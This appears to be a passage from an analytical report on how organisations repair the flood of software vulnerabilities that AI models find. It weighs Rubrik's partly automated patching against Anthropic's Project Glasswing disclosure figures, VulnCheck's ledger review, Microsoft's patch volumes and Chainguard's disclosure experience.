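Comparing AI repairs with human ones is fairer than expecting perfection. *SoK* (2025), an earlier survey of automated repair, cites research in which about 12% of security patches were defective. About 7% did not fully fix the flaw, and 5% introduced a new one. The AI failure rates above are much higher, but several come from unusually hard tasks, and no one has tested engineers on the same tasks under the same conditions.

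*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which eight doctoral students repaired small Python programs, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model. When working alone, the students produced two fixes that passed the visible tests but failed the security tests; with the model, they produced none. The researchers had expected more such fixes with AI help. With 16 submissions in each condition, the difference could easily be chance.

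Human reviewers can also misjudge patches. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers assessing each one, and all five agreed on only 118. Rubrik's engineers should be better at judging patches to their own product, since the developers in the experiment had not written or maintained the programs. But one engineer's approval still doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct, especially if that engineer has dozens more to review the same day.

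### Does trust limit automation?

Nithrakashyap wrote that "trustworthy automation and maximum automation pull in different directions", and that Rubrik chose trustworthy automation. The two goals do largely conflict at any given time, because if a company automates the most reliable classes of fixes first, each class it adds will be less reliable than the ones before. But as models and tests improve, more classes become reliable enough to automate. Better tests therefore make automation more trustworthy and also let the company automate more.

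The statement also doesn't distinguish between writing a patch and approving it, and a company can automate the first without the second. Claude Security offers AI help with every type of finding but requires human approval for every patch. Rubrik divides the work by class of flaw, but it might still use the model to draft the fixes assigned to its engineers. The time saved would then depend on how much faster an engineer can check a draft than write a fix.

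Le and colleagues argue that a patch that stops one attack but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it hides the remaining flaw and gives false assurance. If the team then closes the issue, nobody may look at the flaw again. An incomplete patch can still be useful as temporary protection if the issue stays open until an engineer fixes the cause.

Limiting automation to the classes of issue it fixes reliably also leaves Rubrik with a problem that Nithrakashyap identified but did not resolve. If engineers can't fix issues as fast as they are found, the automated route has to fix the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 validated issues arrive each week and engineers can fix 20. The automated route then has to fix at least half. If the reliable classes cover only a quarter, 30 issues go to the engineers and their backlog grows by ten a week. Rubrik has not published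 the share of issues that its automated route handles.

Rubrik nevertheless has a better reason than most software companies to accept a longer queue. When a patch breaks a feature that people use every day, they complain and the company can fix it. But a patch that damages recovery could go unnoticed for months, until a customer who has lost the original data tries to restore it.

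## Whether flaws found through Project Glasswing get fixed

Rubrik automates some of its repairs on the premise that people can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic's published counts of the flaws it reports to open-source projects through Project Glasswing offer a partial test of that premise. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 bugs of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Patches took two weeks on average. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes.

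### Anthropic's explanations in May

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they get before publication, so the company expected many more patches soon. It was also probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to search for the change with Claude. Finally, it conceded that the low count partly reflected a real problem, because even at a fairly slow pace of disclosure, Mythos Preview was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

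Only the overload explanation supports Rubrik's premise. If timing and missed patches were the whole explanation, the count would have caught up after the 90 days, but it hasn't. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged, without giving a number, that some serious flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after the company had reported them. Anthropic gave the software's maintainers another 30 days, which suggests that many of these flaws were also unpatched.

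The two-week average probably makes repair look faster than it is. Anthropic could time only completed patches, so the average leaves out the 455 bugs still unpatched, and easy fixes tend to come first.

Anthropic also had a backlog of 827 serious flaws that it had confirmed but not yet reported, nearly twice as many as maintainers had received and not patched. Schneier found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had patches. One reason is that most had not yet been reported to anyone who could patch them.

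### What VulnCheck counted in November

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, reviewed the programme's results on 9 November and found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That was only 15 more than Garrity had counted two months earlier, although Anthropic had added 4,613 entries in between. Garrity wrote that the result "looks like a staggering failure".

The ledger lists flaws in open-source software that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry shows a hash and a date, plus a status and severity once Anthropic has sent the report. On 2 November the ledger covered 7,349 of the 37,966 findings that Anthropic's models had produced.

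In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) covered the review for Infosecurity Magazine and gave a full breakdown of the entries.

| Status in the ledger, 2 November | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

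Anthropic's own dashboard shows a much higher 629 patches for the same day, out of 5,087 reported flaws. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) and KIberblick pointed out the difference, which Anthropic's notes on the dashboard don't explain.

The ledger's 217 fixed entries and 4,866 others reported to maintainers add up to 5,083, four fewer than Anthropic's total of 5,087. The two counts probably cover nearly the same flaws, and the ledger probably still lists as reported about 400 that Anthropic counts as patched. The ledger has lagged before. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found only 27 fixed entries, although Anthropic had already mentioned 88 published advisories.

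Anthropic's count of 629 is therefore probably the better estimate of fixes, though it comes from the company under review. The increase of 15 since September may reflect how Anthropic updates the ledger more than how fast maintainers fix flaws.

The fix rate depends even more on which total is used. Poireault wrote that the 217 fixes were less than 0.5% of all the vulnerabilities Anthropic said it had found. The correct figure is 0.57%, but more importantly, most of those 37,966 findings never reached a maintainer. The 629 patches are about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers.

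That percentage still understates the share of real flaws that maintainers fixed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for all the findings at once. Some of those reports are false positives, which need no patch.

Garrity also misread the number of duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic calls a finding a "duplicate" when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, but in the review Garrity took the increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic marks issues that were already known as "withdrawn", a label it also uses for other reasons. The increase is therefore evidence of poor sorting at Anthropic and had no bearing on how fast anyone wrote patches.

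Even with these corrections, the review supports part of Rubrik's premise. Nearly 4,500 reported flaws had no known patch in early November, and maintainers had not acknowledged more than 1,400 of the reports.

Some maintainers have changed how they handle reports. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since 26 October, because it was receiving an "avalanche" of reports. Curl can still fix an important flaw quickly. DIGIT reported that curl's lead developer, Stenberg, credited Anthropic with finding a significant vulnerability that the project fixed in October.

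A smaller effort has had much better results. KIberblick runs an AI-assisted search for flaws in open-source software and says it has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. It checks each finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before contacting a maintainer. The figures are KIberblick's own, and 120 reports are far easier to handle than 5,000. Still, they suggest that those who report flaws can raise the share that gets fixed by sending fewer reports and checking them well.

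### Anthropic's response

Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic to comment on the review, but the company had not replied when the article appeared on 11 November. Five days later Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines. The announcement does not mention VulnCheck, and there is no sign that Anthropic meant it as a reply.

From 1 January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix a high- or critical-severity flaw before Anthropic publishes it, and 45 days for less serious flaws. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days, instead of 45, after a patch becomes available. It made exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and the new deadlines don't apply to findings that nobody has reviewed.

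Anthropic argued that the old deadline rested on two outdated assumptions, that people write fixes at human speed and that two parties rarely find the same bug. Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic now sees separate parties finding the same bug more often. This makes Garrity's general worry about delay reasonable, even though the ledger's duplicates don't support it.

A shorter deadline makes each fix more urgent without giving volunteers more time to work on it. Anthropic promised to include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project. But if maintainers keep patching at the present rate, the new policy will make more flaws public before anyone has fixed them.

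### Why the May and November figures do not form a trend

Anthropic's May estimate and VulnCheck's November count cover different sets of flaws, so comparing them doesn't show that maintainers had almost stopped fixing flaws.

| Date and source | Flaws included | Reported | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, Anthropic's estimate | High and critical severity | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard | All severities | 1,596 | 97 (6%) |
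| 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard | All severities | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |
| 2 November, VulnCheck's count of the ledger | All severities | 5,083 | 217 (4%) |

The share appears to fall from 14% to 4% between the top and bottom rows, and to double between the dashboard's earlier and later figures. The dashboard figures, which Anthropic first published on 22 May, come closest to a fair comparison. But Anthropic later removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from the number reported, and each total includes both flaws reported months earlier and flaws reported days earlier.

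Anthropic could properly measure repair speed by tracking all the flaws reported in one month and counting how many had patches after 30, 60 and 90 days. It has the dates to do this. It has called the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the true positive rate, but has warned that patches take a long time to appear.

### When a company owns the code

Rubrik is in a much better position to fix flaws than most open-source projects because its own engineers maintain its code. It can assign one of them to a flaw the same day and release a patch without an outsider's agreement.

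Anthropic may have the same advantage with its own systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported the figure at the end of November. By Anthropic's latest count at the time, open-source maintainers had patched 629 flaws. The difference is hard to interpret because a "security issue" can be as small as a wrong setting, and the article does not mention how many issues remain or how Anthropic found them.

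Microsoft also owns its code, but it still fell behind on fixing it. The newsroom ProPublica viewed a recording of a mid-May internal meeting at which a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to patch what Mythos Preview was finding. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for managing shared documents. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical bugs first, turn to the important ones in August and then start on about 300 moderate ones. As of mid-May, Microsoft had not patched most of the hundreds of critical and important bugs the model had found in its other popular products.

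Microsoft then released far more patches. It fixed more than 200 flaws in June and more than 600 in July, according to ProPublica. In October it fixed more than 1,400. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026), from the security news site Krebs on Security, reported that this was more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credited language models for the volume.

These totals cover flaws from every source, and Microsoft's backlog may have grown at the same time. But if the monthly counts are comparable, the company's monthly fixes rose about sevenfold in four months. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had "invested heavily in both people as well as AI-powered triage". Rubrik, by contrast, concluded that adding reviewers would not solve the problem.

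How fast a company fixes flaws also depends on what else it wants its engineers to do. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the company treated security fixes as a cost and preferred to put its best engineers on new products. Rubrik faces the same choice between fixes and new products on a smaller scale. It has not published a fix rate, so outsiders can't tell which it has favored.

Rubrik's software presumably includes open-source components that others maintain, as nearly all commercial software does. If a flaw is in one of those components, Rubrik has to wait for the maintainers to fix it, or patch its own copy and keep that copy up to date with later versions.

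### Customers still have to install the patch

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, but cautions that many users may not have installed it. The same can be true of any Rubrik software that customers run on their own equipment.

Projects can fix a flaw years before users of older versions are warned about it. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the security company Chainguard described Athena, its system for handling flaws in open-source software. Athena had received more than 40,000 findings since June, many of them only in old versions that people were still using. Chainguard chose about 50 such flaws for its first disclosures. The projects had already fixed all of them in their newest versions, sometimes years earlier, but nobody had published a warning, so security scanners did not alert users of the old versions.

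Open-source projects usually tell users of old versions to upgrade rather than fix the old code. Rubrik could instead patch each version it still supports, but every extra version adds work and needs its own tests.

Chainguard also disagrees with Rubrik about which step is hardest. It had produced more than 2,000 patches and wrote that "generating fixes was never the bottleneck"; it found responsible disclosure harder. Chainguard has an interest in stressing that problem because it helps companies manage open-source software, and most of the 40,000 findings still had no patch. But its experience is a useful warning that writing patches faster may only move the backlog to the next stage.

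Anthropic advised software companies in May to make updates as easy as possible to install and to be more persistent with customers who run versions with known flaws. Following this advice might protect Rubrik's customers more than writing patches a few days sooner, because a customer who waits three months to install an update gains little if Rubrik finished it in one week instead of two.

### Fixing everything or fixing what attackers will use

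Known flaws have increased across the industry. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

On 9 November, VulnCheck's own review put the total at 93,450 CVEs, the numbered entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. At the year's average pace of about 2,000 a week, the different dates explain only part of the gap between the two totals, so the counting methods probably differed too.

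If the number of recorded flaws more than doubled and attackers kept using 1.4% of them, the number they used also more than doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. But about 70 of every 71 recorded flaws have no known exploitation, so a company that patches every flaw in the order it arrives will spend most of its time on flaws that no attacker is known to have used.

Garrity found an even lower share among the flaws credited to Anthropic. Attackers had used two of the 442, or 0.45%, whereas Garrity would have expected about six at the industry's rate. One of the two was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that exposed its database to people without an account.

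Garrity presented this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It may be, but the numbers are small and many of the flaws became public only recently. A successful programme would also produce a low share, since its purpose is to fix flaws before attackers find them.

Exploitation figures are a good guide to which published patches an organisation should install first, but they help Rubrik much less with its own code. Nobody outside the company should know about a flaw that Mythos Preview has just found there, so the absence of attacks doesn't mean the flaw is safe to leave. Rubrik has to judge the danger itself, using the context in its harness.

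Severity ratings are an imperfect substitute for that judgement. KIberblick cited an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers put the share at 51.3%. A team that treated every finding Claude rated high or critical as urgent could postpone only 8.5% of them all.

Attackers can combine minor flaws, so a company that fixes only the worst ones is still at risk. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, told ProPublica that Microsoft might be underestimating this risk. He argued that companies should assign staff to flaws of every severity. Microsoft replied that it had long considered such combinations.

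Even flaws of low or moderate severity can be dangerous. Only seven of the more than 600 flaws that Microsoft patched in July were rated that low, and attackers were already using one of them. One in seven shouldn't be taken as a typical rate, because Microsoft may have patched that flaw because of the attacks.

Nguyen's point doesn't mean a company must fix every minor flaw at once. An attack that depends on four flaws fails if any one of them is fixed, so a team that knows about the combination can start with the easiest repair. Finding the combinations is the hard part, but a model that can build them for attackers can also help defenders look for them.

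Rubrik's automated process could make minor flaws less work to fix, at least in the classes it repairs reliably. But every patch carries a risk of damaging recovery. If an attacker can't reach a minor flaw, it may therefore be safer to wait for the next planned release, which gets a full round of tests, than to patch immediately.
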